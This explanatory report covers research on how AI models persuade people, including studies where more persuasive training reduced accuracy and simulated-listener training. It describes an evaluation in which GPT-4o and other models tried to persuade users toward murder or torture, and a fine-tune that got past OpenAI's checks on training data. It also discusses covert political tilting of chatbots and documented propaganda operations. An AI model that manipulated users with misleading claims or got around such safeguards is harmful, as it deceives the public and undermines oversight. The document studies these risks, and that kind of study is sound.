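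Among models given the same general chat training, larger ones were more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, the effect of size was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, probably because their developers train them in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, even though the two are thought to be the same size. That 3.2-point difference is larger than the projected gain from ten times more computation. OpenAI does not publish enough about its post-training to show why the newer version was more persuasive. The increase may have been a side effect of making the model more informative or more pleasant to talk to, in which case a company can make a model more persuasive without intending to.

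Personal data helped less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the person's initial rating and written explanation, and in some conditions their age, party, education and other details. They also used such data in both kinds of persuasion training. No method added more than a point. Earlier experiments had found no clear benefit. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader did no better than its best untailored message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor making it interactive was clearly better than a generic message.

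The British study's larger sample could detect a small benefit from tailoring that the other studies might have missed. Its results also contradict those of Argyle and colleagues on whether interaction adds to persuasion. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more.

### More claims, and more false ones

To find what the more persuasive conversations had in common, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in every conversation, such as statistics or statements about what a law does. They called this count the conversation's information density. GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims across about 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims were usually more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Density accounted for 44 per cent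 of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions, and for 75 per cent among commercial models.

Information density predicts persuasion well in these figures, but this does not prove that it causes persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions, and an instruction to use evidence may change a reply's tone and structure as well as the number of claims. The pattern also has exceptions. In the third experiment, models told to show that other people agreed with the position made 12 claims per conversation, compared with four under the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive.

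Reward modelling made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive, but the number of claims explains little of that gain. It added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from which facts the judge preferred or how directly a reply answered the person's objections.

The researchers then had another version of GPT-4o, with access to web search, rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. To test these ratings, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated closely with the model's (0.84). Overall, 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

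Accuracy often fell when persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate. The next table shows how changes in training affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
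|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation, Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward modelling, commercial models (third experiment) | +0.8 | −0.3 (not significant) |

According to the paper's abstract, methods that increased persuasiveness "systematically decreased factual accuracy". The models in the last row are an exception, as they became slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy. Larger models were also both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones with the same chat training. The trade-off is therefore a strong tendency in this study, but an operator may be able to avoid it.

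False claims also seem to have been a by-product of persuasion and to have done little to cause it. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. When they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Models may make more false claims when instructed to keep producing evidence because they run out of facts they have learned reliably.

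Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how far an operator could shift people's views by combining all these methods. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the combination of model, training, instructions and personal data. These conversations moved views by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, the effect was about 26 points. The 500 conversations contained 22.5 claims each on average, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conversations.

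### Why the training signal is the hard part

Feedback on persuasion has to come from people, so it is much slower to collect than feedback on arithmetic, where a program can mark a million answers in seconds. Someone has to state a view, talk with the model and then state their view again, which produces a single number for how much the view changed. If the conversation lasted seven turns, the developer can't tell from that number which reply made the difference.

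The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, worked out how much of this feedback money could buy. She imagined a developer with $100 million who paid people $20 an hour to chat with a model and report their opinions:

- $100 million ÷ $20 an hour = 5 million hours
- 5 million hours × 6 ten-minute conversations an hour = 30 million conversations

Barnes saw this as a reason to think a training signal would be easy to get. The British study suggests that a developer could make progress with far fewer conversations than she estimated. Its judge was trained on 56,283, about 1/530 of her figure. At her rates, that many ten-minute conversations would cost roughly $190,000 in wages, plus the cost of recruitment and computing.

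Barnes also pointed out that asking people for their opinion straight after a conversation measures a short-term effect, and that what they say may differ from what they believe. A larger budget would not solve this problem. She distinguished beliefs that guide people's actions from those they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. The second kind is probably easier to change and matters less. A model rewarded according to people's immediate answers could become very good at changing the opinions they report without affecting what they later do.

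The first British experiment shows how misleading immediate answers can be. A month later, the researchers asked participants for their views again. The table gives the effects for people who discussed one of the ten issues with GPT-4o in the first round of conversations, or read its 200-word message instead.

| Treatment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 |
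| Written message | 6.1 | 3.0 |

About 36 per cent of the conversation's effect remained after a month, so some of the change was real. (In a second round of conversations on a wider range of issues, 42 per cent remained.) But the conversation's advantage over the message had almost disappeared. The later estimates are imprecise, and the true difference could still be a point or two. Even so, a developer who relied on immediate answers would have been confident that conversation worked better, and the answers a month later give little support for that.

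Barnes pointed out that developers can run follow-up surveys or watch how people's use of a product changes over time. These methods would give a better signal, but they would be slower and more expensive because people have to come back, and some will not. A developer could collect follow-up answers once and train a judge to predict them. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their judge on immediate answers and ran their follow-up before they introduced reward modelling, so nobody knows how much of the three points that reward modelling added for the small Llama would have lasted.

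### Replacing people with simulated listeners

Getting a training signal is even harder for reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to adjust a model over many rounds. Each round needs new conversations with the latest version of the model. Comparing several attempts on the same listener from the same starting point also helps, but a person who has heard one attempt cannot forget it before the next. A language model playing the listener can start over as often as the developer likes, and the developer avoids paying participants for their time.

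Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small Llama model in this way, using an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion. In this theory, a sender chooses what information to reveal, and a receiver updates their beliefs sensibly. Suppose the receiver thinks a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true and will endorse it if the chance reaches 50 per cent. A sender who always reveals the truth wins an endorsement in 30 cases out of 100.

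The sender can do better by being selective. It could issue a favourable report in all 30 cases where the claim is true and in 30 of the 70 where it is false, perhaps by running tests that tend to come out well. The claim is then true in half of the 60 cases with a favourable report. Even a receiver who knows the sender's method will put the chance at 50 per cent and endorse the claim all 60 times. This doubles the sender's success, and the sender never misstates what its tests found.

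In the experiments, the sender was a model with 3 billion parameters and the receiver was another model that never changed. The receiver chose one of seven positions on a claim, and the sender's reward depended on how far that choice moved in the sender's favour. After training, the sender was about as persuasive as much larger models, and the improvement carried over to receivers that were not used in training.

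Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether the receiver's reactions in 149 transcripts were reasonable. The sender in those transcripts was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The human study therefore supports the choice of receiver but doesn't show whether the trained sender can persuade a person.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of identifying which reply affected the outcome. Its simulated listener has a hidden personality that makes it resist in a particular way. It may be certain of its view, feel that its identity is under threat, dislike pressure or be torn between two motives. The listener also follows rules that the researchers adapted from psychology. One rule makes it permanently resistant to any strategy that the persuader uses more than twice without progress.

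After each exchange, the researchers make a temporary copy of the conversation and use it to ask the listener three yes-or-no questions, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. They read the probabilities that the listener assigns to "yes" and "no", rather than its written answer, and combine them into a score between −1 and 1. They then delete the copy, so the persuader never sees the questions. The persuader is rewarded for a reply that raises the score and penalized for one that lowers it. If the score rises from −0.2 to 0.1 and then falls to 0, the persuader is rewarded for the first reply and penalized for the second, before the listener has made a decision. A separate reward for the final decision keeps the persuader from pleasing the listener indefinitely without asking for a commitment.

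The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on 120 new scenarios about health, money, work, education and relationships. The simulated listener fully accepted the proposal in 63 of them.

| Persuader | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Trained with rewards for each reply | 52.5% |
| Best of the models trained without them | 35.8% |
| Best off-the-shelf model, with instructions only | 25.8% |

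Outright rejections were uncommon for every system, at 4 to 11 per cent. The trained model did better mainly because fewer of its conversations ended without a decision, so it seems to have learned to win over hesitant listeners more than opposed ones.

These gains are large, but they come from simulated listeners. The main test used the same listener model that the persuader had trained against, so some of the improvement could come from learning that model's quirks. Liu and colleagues found that the skill transferred to other simulated listeners, which makes that explanation less likely. The skill still might not transfer to people, because language models may share weaknesses that people don't have.

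In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) repeatedly asked people for their beliefs during a conversation and compared the results with simulated listeners. Language models that had only been told to play a person failed to reproduce how people's beliefs changed. Liu and colleagues' listener is more elaborate, but they chose its exact rules themselves, so it may also differ from real people. Moore proposes a listener that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates it after every message.

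*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains a language model to match the beliefs that mathematical models of human judgement predict. If the mathematical model predicts a belief of 70 per cent and the language model reports 60 per cent, the language model's reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The trained model can simulate people only as realistically as the mathematical model does.

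Simulated listeners can also make Barnes's problem of lasting belief look solved when it isn't. Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained a model to ask for donations and penalised it when the listener agreed and then backed out. The listeners backed out less often, and donations rose slightly. But a simulated listener that still agrees at the end of a conversation is no evidence of what a person will think a month later.

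The best sign that such training can work on people comes from El and Zou's sales pitches, where real people preferred the trained Llama's version about as often as the simulated audience did. But choosing between two product pitches is much easier than changing a political opinion. For political opinions, the strongest evidence that training makes a model more persuasive is still the British study, which used real people both to train its judge and to measure the results.

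## Would anyone build them deliberately? The arguments for and against

At Barnes's rates, the conversations that trained the British study's judge would cost about $190,000 in wages, which many governments, companies and political parties could afford. Whether any would spend the money depends on what they would gain and risk. People were arguing about this before chatbots worked well, so some of their predictions can now be checked against what happened.

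### The argument from falling costs

Kokotajlo made an early case in his 2020 essay on persuasion tools. It has four main premises:

- Language models make it cheap to measure subtle things about people, including their ideology, and developers can train a system toward anything they can measure.
- The tools get fast feedback. They can learn constantly from a whole population, while earlier propagandists relied on slow and noisy signs of success.
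- Small gains are worth having. Kokotajlo's examples were a tool that makes a group's messages spread 10 per cent better and a coach that makes requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed.
- Ethics and risk may be what has kept people from building stronger tools. If so, there is an "overhang" of things that somebody could build but nobody has. As AI improves, the cost and risk fall until one operator goes ahead, and that operator's success draws in others with more money.

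He concluded that persuasion tools might well improve faster than people's defences before AI could do most human work. He expected the shift to be modest, and gave a 5 per cent chance that this problem would matter more than AI alignment.

The premise about small gains is the easiest to accept. If a campaign asks a million people for a donation and 10 per cent agree, a coach that raises the rate to 13 per cent brings in 30,000 more donors. The premises about measurement and feedback are only partly right. A language model can often infer people's politics from what they write, but quick feedback does not show whether a change of mind lasts.

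The overhang argument depends on why people have held back. Cheaper AI will remove the obstacle if it is cost, but will change little if potential operators doubt that the tools would help them or fear being caught. The argument also doesn't specify a date or price at which the cascade should begin, so a year without a cascade is never strong evidence against it.

### Who would pay

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes also argued that there would be demand for these tools. Companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and a small percentage of that would fund a major research programme. She guessed that worldwide spending on propaganda was tens of billions of dollars a year, though she found no reliable estimate. Religious and political movements also want to pass on their beliefs intact, and those that try hardest to do so tend to grow. Entertainment companies have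 their own reasons to develop realistic and attractive AI characters, so a propagandist would not have to pay for all the underlying technology.

However, an industry that wants a tool can't always build it. Barnes pointed out that although the pharmaceutical industry is enormous, the AI company DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Advertisers might likewise want a persuasion tool for years without having the skill to make a good one.

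She also doubted that the tools would work well enough to be worth building. Her main reason was that our ancestors lived among people who could gain by manipulating them, so natural selection should have favoured those who were hard to manipulate. She therefore expected there to be few easy ways to make people change their behaviour in important ways after a short encounter with someone they have no reason to trust. The evidence she found was consistent with this. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have very small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

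The chatbots in the British study changed people's answers within minutes, but most of the change faded within a month. The study also measured stated opinions, and the evolutionary argument is about important actions, so the results do not refute it.

The argument also has a gap, because people do let those they trust influence them. Barnes thought an AI companion that someone talked to for months might affect their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. She gave a 30 per cent chance that about $100 million of extra effort could produce such a companion well before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning, and the same chance for an assistant that people relied on to filter their news. She gave a 15 per cent chance for an AI that could win most people's trust in a single encounter. She called these numbers "very made-up". If she was right about trust,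 the companies best placed to persuade people are those whose products people already use every day.

### What a government might do with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses an economic model to examine what a ruling elite would do if it could pay to change public opinion. In each period, the elite wants one of two policies, depending on circumstances that change at random, and can enact it only if at least half the public supports it. Changing a few people's opinions is cheap, but the cost rises faster than the number of people persuaded.

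Suppose that getting the policy it wants is worth 10 to a government, and that shifting public support by x percentage points costs (x ÷ 10)². A shift of 10 points costs 1, 20 points costs 4 and 30 points costs 9. Today 80 per cent of the public supports the policy the government wants, but there is an even chance that next year the government will want the opposite. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity next year's costs count the same as today's.

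| Choice today | Cost today | Cost of reversing next year | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave support at 80% | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Lower support to 70% | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The government does better by paying to make its own policy less popular, because it still has a majority today and a smaller majority is cheaper to overturn if it changes its mind. Kunievsky proves that a single elite facing costs of this kind either leaves opinion alone or pushes it toward an even split, an effect he calls a "polarization pull". The incentive comes from uncertainty about which policy the government will want later, so a government that knew it would want the same policy next year would have no reason to do this.

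Cheaper persuasion gives the government more reason to use it. If support starts at 90 per cent in the same example, the government does nothing, because keeping a reversal possible would cost at least 5.3 on average and the chance to reverse is worth only 5. If AI halves the price of persuasion, the cost falls to 2.7, and the government pushes support down to about 77 per cent.

When two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, the next government can easily win over an evenly split public. The current one may therefore prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival more than it gained. At the original costs, a rival would find it worthwhile to move support by at most about 32 points, so a majority of 82 per cent would be safe. At a quarter of those costs, the rival could bring even unanimous support down to 50 per cent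 for 6.25, and no majority would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, too, high costs can keep a society cohesive, while low costs lead both elites to push the public toward an even split.

"Polarisation" here means how evenly the public divides on a single yes-or-no question. It doesn't measure how far apart the two sides are or how much they dislike each other, so a country could split 50–50 on a tax without any ill feeling.

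The model also leaves out most of the reasons an elite might hesitate. Its elite can buy any shift in opinion at a known price, the public never notices or resents it, and the opposition cannot campaign until it takes power. Kunievsky assumes the elite will adopt cheaper persuasion and asks what follows. The result therefore supports the conditional claim that if persuasion works reliably, governments will want more of it as the price falls, and some may have a reason to divide the public on purpose.

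### A forecast of mass propaganda, and its review

In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. Its entry for 2024, as quoted in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), describes trained tools in the strict sense, because developers train some models to produce content that, according to random polling, pushes people toward a chosen opinion. Health campaigners are the first to use the method, in 2022, to reduce vaccine hesitancy, and political campaigns use it heavily before the 2024 US election. China and other countries pursue the technology with even more enthusiasm. By 2026 in the story, AI propaganda and censorship have helped divide Americans into ideological camps that use separate internet services.

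Much of the rest of the story came true. The 2025 evaluation graded 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 correct, nine partly correct and seven wrong. The grader spent only about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, but noticed that claims about technology were generally more accurate than claims about society.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the missing rise in AI-generated propaganda among the few errors in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. Kokotajlo agreed in an interview with Collier (2026) for the magazine *Asterisk*, titled *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. "I think I basically missed this," he said, adding that AI propaganda had happened but on a smaller scale than he had feared. He still had "huge error bars" on the size of the effect, because the people who run bot farms and track their results do not publish papers.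 He thought the effect might be exactly as large as he had predicted without anyone realising, or it might be negligible.

The miss counts against some parts of the forecast more than others. It counts heavily against the prediction that AI would split the internet, because everyone would have noticed a split. Some sorting did happen after Elon Musk bought Twitter and other users moved to Truth Social or Bluesky. In a reply to the 2025 evaluation, Kokotajlo joked that this might mean things were "basically on track lol". But he told Collier that many people on the left had stayed on X, and he accepted her point that the sorting had not needed a push from AI.

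The miss is weaker evidence about secret projects. Suppose someone in 2021 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a major AI company would be covertly training its chatbot to shift political opinions by 2026. If such a project had a 60 per cent chance of leaking, hearing nothing should lower their estimate to 29 per cent. If the chance of a leak was only 10 per cent, their estimate should fall to 47 per cent. A leak probability of 60 per cent seems more realistic for a big company, because a large project needs engineers, survey data and approval from managers. For a small team working for an intelligence service, the probability might be closer to 10 per cent.

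### Reasons to hold back

Kokotajlo used to attribute the miss to governments, companies and campaigns adopting the technology more slowly than he had feared. He told Collier he was no longer sure this was true. The interview suggests several other explanations, and Barnes's essay supports some of them. The table rates how strongly each should restrain four kinds of operator. These judgements are based mostly on the operators' incentives, because direct evidence about their decisions is scarce.

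| Reason | States | Campaigns | Advertisers | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects are hard to measure | Weak | Moderate | Weak for sales | Strong |
| Exposure brings backlash | Weak under censorship, moderate elsewhere | Moderate | Weak if open, strong if hidden | Strong |
| Taking sides offends the other side | None | None | Moderate | Strong |
| A model's politics are hard to shift subtly | Weak | Weak | None | Moderate |
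| Attention may pay better | Weak | Weak | Mixed | Strong |

States have the fewest reasons for restraint. They have long paid for propaganda without good evidence that it works. Barnes cites estimates that Chinese party workers wrote about 500 million social media posts, or one in every 200, and a report that Russia's Internet Research Agency was spending $1.25 million a month on disinformation campaigns around the 2016 US election. Work of this kind is easy to automate, and China's propaganda department had published plans to use AI to monitor opinion and to create and target content. The plans don't prove that it did so, and one study Barnes cites, based on data from 2016, found that the Chinese state was not automating its propaganda at all. An authoritarian government can also control opinion by censorship, which is much simpler than training a system to change minds. In 2017, two chatbots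 in China disappeared after criticising the Communist Party and came back altered.

Campaigns exist to take sides, so they don't need to hedge between parties. Their effects are harder to measure because votes are secret, but they can test messages in surveys. Fading effects matter less to a campaign than to a government, because a campaign needs people to agree with it only until they vote. Barnes found studies in which propaganda or partisan media shifted vote shares by one or two percentage points, enough to decide a close election. A campaign should worry most about a scandal shortly before the vote, which is a stronger reason to avoid covert methods than to avoid a chatbot that openly argues for its candidate.

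Advertisers would plainly build persuasion tools, if the term includes systems that sell things. An advertiser can count purchases, so it has a better training signal than any propagandist. Barnes mentions a claim that the Japanese version of the chatbot Xiaoice turned more people into customers than coupons or ordinary advertising campaigns did. But most advertisers have no interest in their customers' politics, and could lose some of them by favouring a party. Publishers and platforms that sell advertising space earn money from attention instead. Barnes quotes a leaked report, whose reliability she questioned, which found that most operators of troll farms, which run networks of fake accounts and pages, were after money and posted whatever drew the most engagement.

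AI companies have the strongest reasons not to bias their own chatbots. Kokotajlo thought they were probably hedging their bets between political factions. They would also have to measure whether they were changing users' minds and train on the result, which he called "a substantial technical problem". He thought Google might find this easier than OpenAI because it has access to more of its users' data. Engagement is simpler to measure and brings in money directly. Someone at OpenAI had told him that, in their opinion, the product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. This is hearsay about one company, but companies do have that incentive.

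Kokotajlo and Collier disagreed about how much it matters that a model's politics are hard to shift. Collier argued that models from different companies, even Chinese ones, give similar answers on many controversial questions because they learn from similar text, and that developers have struggled to build in subtle nudges. A Chinese developer had told her that official ideology was only a crude outer layer on Chinese models. Kokotajlo found this plausible but warned that a competent company would hide what it was doing. He said that making Grok talk about "white genocide" backfired because it was so obvious, and that anyone serious about winning votes for the Republicans would tilt the model only very slightly. He did not believe that any company was doing this, partly because no whistleblower had come forward.

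This difficulty concerns a model's default opinions, and it hardly affects someone who tells a model which side to argue. The models in the British study argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. A campaign or government can therefore turn an existing model into a persuasion tool by instructing it, without any AI company choosing to build one, unless the law, the company's rules or the model's refusals prevent it.

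### What the law and company rules prohibit

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate with accurate facts is lawful persuasion and falls outside the ban. The ban might cover a deceptive chatbot, but someone would have to show such harm, and it is unclear whether a changed vote would count. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to restrain the governments with the most reason to build AI persuasion tools.

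Company rules can be stricter than the law, but they have shifted from what a model is able to do toward what customers do with it. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of the dangerous capabilities that the company would track before releasing a model. The second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also missing from a secondary list of capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, such as long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework", through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations into misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

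The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's new framework covers only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion fits some of these criteria poorly, because a slow shift in public opinion is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible, and its effects are hard to measure. That difficulty makes a persuasion tool less attractive to build, but it also makes tracking the risk harder to justify.

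The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best features of the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter. In the same article, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. Adler was not discussing persuasion, but his objection is relevant to it because the judge in the British study was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o.

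Unlike tests before release, restrictions on use can be enforced only if OpenAI notices the misuse, and a request for a speech in favour of lower taxes looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a political party. But a capability test would not have settled what to do about persuasion. The same skill makes a model good at propaganda and at explaining why people should stop smoking, so a company could hardly refuse to release every persuasive model.

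European rules may bring some of the tracking back. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company assesses systemic risks under the code.

### Whether models agree to persuade

If a customer breaks the rules, the model itself may still refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested this with the Attempt to Persuade Eval. It measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds, which let them study topics too dangerous to try on real people. One model is told to convince a user of a statement. Another plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The 600 statements, 100 in each of six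 categories, range from harmless opinions about cake to encouragement of murder and torture.

Every model tried to persuade on all the harmless topics. On controversial subjects, such as whether vaccination should be a personal choice, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini ever refused. The models differed most on the extreme topics. GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of the 100, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on around 30, and several others on almost none. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 acts, it refused every time. Its developers had apparently trained it more thoroughly to refuse to help with a crime than to refuse to persuade someone to commit one.

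Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using a method that gets around the company's checks on training data. The fine-tuned model attempted persuasion on 93 to 100 per cent of topics in each extreme category, including categories where the original model had often refused.

The results depend somewhat on the judge. Across five models as judge and two as the user, GPT-4o's rate on extreme topics ranged from 56 to 74 per cent. Three researchers who labelled a sample of messages by hand agreed with the main judge 84 per cent of the time. A larger limitation is that the test counts even a half-hearted argument as an attempt, so it does not measure how many people the messages would have convinced.

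Developers can reduce models' attempts to persuade people on extreme topics when they choose to. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the researchers told Google about their findings, the next version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes large reductions in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as well. Google's improvement did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

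Even the most careful of these companies have concentrated on terrorism, violence and abuse. A party that wants a chatbot to argue about taxes or immigration could use most of the models in the 2025 test, or download an open model. In a small student project, Begmuratov (2026) asked four open models to promote 100 conspiracy theories, and they complied between 85 and 100 per cent of the time. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can also change its instructions or retrain it without the developer knowing.

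## AI propaganda systems known to have been built

People who run propaganda campaigns seldom explain their intentions, so outsiders have to infer them from leaked files, purchasing plans, prompts that an AI company found on its own servers, or mistakes in the published text.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement paper | An organisation wants a propaganda tool | Whether anyone builds or uses it |
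| Leaked plan or sales document | What a company privately offers, or says it has done | Whether the claims are true |
| Operator's prompts | Which views the operator told a model to promote | Who ordered the work, and whether anyone saw the result |
| Traces in published text | That a model wrote it, and sometimes under what instructions | Who gave the instructions |

Prompts are the strongest evidence of intent, because operators write them to get work done and don't expect outsiders to read them. But the public usually sees only the extracts that an AI company chooses to publish, along with the company's judgement about who the customer was. Sales documents are weaker evidence, because a company looking for contracts has a reason to exaggerate. Procurement papers are reliable evidence of what the buyer wants, but they usually predate the product.

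None of this evidence is well suited to identifying a trained tool. Doing that would require records such as survey answers from before and after people saw the messages.

### Plans and sales claims

In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed that they had internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes 399 pages of documents and calls the company's main product the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System". GoLaxy publicly offered to gather data and analyse public sentiment, but it privately claimed, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that it could reshape public opinion for the Chinese government and target individual internet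 users.

That contrast is good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell, but the evidence that it ran campaigns is weaker. Vanderbilt University (2025) said that the company had "apparently deployed" AI-driven propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control. The Record reported that Benson was sceptical of the files at first. Benson still wrote in a later article, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), that the company "claims" to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military.

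The large numbers reported for GoLaxy describe surveillance more than persuasion. The AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy* page lists an allegation that the company tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to Hong Kong's National Security Law. GovCon Exec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns* reports that GoLaxy kept data profiles of more than 2,000 American political and thought leaders. Neither number shows how many people saw its propaganda, or whether anyone received a tailored message. GoLaxy already analyses sentiment, so it could check whether a campaign changed what people posted, but it is unclear whether it has done this or trained a model on the results. GoLaxy also has competitors. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes several for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad.

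The clearest procurement document is a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years, described in *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025). One item is a system of AI agents, possibly several language models with specialised roles, to "increase the scale of influence operations" overseas. The command argued that the online world moves too fast for military staff to keep up, and that a purpose-built program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". A spokesperson confirmed that the command was pursuing AI capabilities, and said that humans would oversee them and that its operations did not target the American public.

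This leaves little doubt about the intention, but the document describes a planned purchase, so there is no reach or effect to report. The request emphasises scale and speed, and a contractor could meet it by prompting existing models, without training any of them to change people's beliefs.

### Operations that reached the public

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, named the network PRISONBREAK. Its operators created the accounts in 2023 but published 99.5 per cent of their posts after January 2025. They used AI to make images and videos, including a video in which fake likenesses of three Iranian singers performed a protest song with altered words.

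The open calls for revolt show what the operators wanted, and the timing of one post suggests they were well informed. On 23 June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, which holds many political prisoners, between 11.17 a.m. and 12.18 p.m. At 12.05, while the strikes were still under way, the operators used one of their accounts to post an AI-generated video of the prison entrance exploding. Several international news outlets republished it as real. From 12.36, the operators told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates.

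Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that the operators probably knew about the attack in advance. They think the most likely operator is an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one, though they could not prove this. They rate the likelihood of American involvement as medium-high.

One post calling people to Evin prison received 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but the others received very few, and the network failed to bring people there. Videos of a supposed nightly balcony protest received 20,000 to 60,000 views each. The operators shared posts in X discussion groups with thousands of members and may have paid for promotion, so the view counts may overstate genuine interest. The call to Evin is unusual because it asked for a visible action, but people had good reason to avoid a prison that Israel had just bombed, even if the video convinced them. The public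 evidence does not show whether the operators measured anyone's beliefs.

AI companies usually describe how far content spreads with the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One content stays in one community on one platform. Categories Two and Three cover spread within and across platforms. Content reaches Category Four when it crosses into other media, such as radio or newspapers, and Category Five when celebrities or other prominent people amplify it. Category Six content leads to a policy response or a call for violence. The scale doesn't measure how many people the content convinced.

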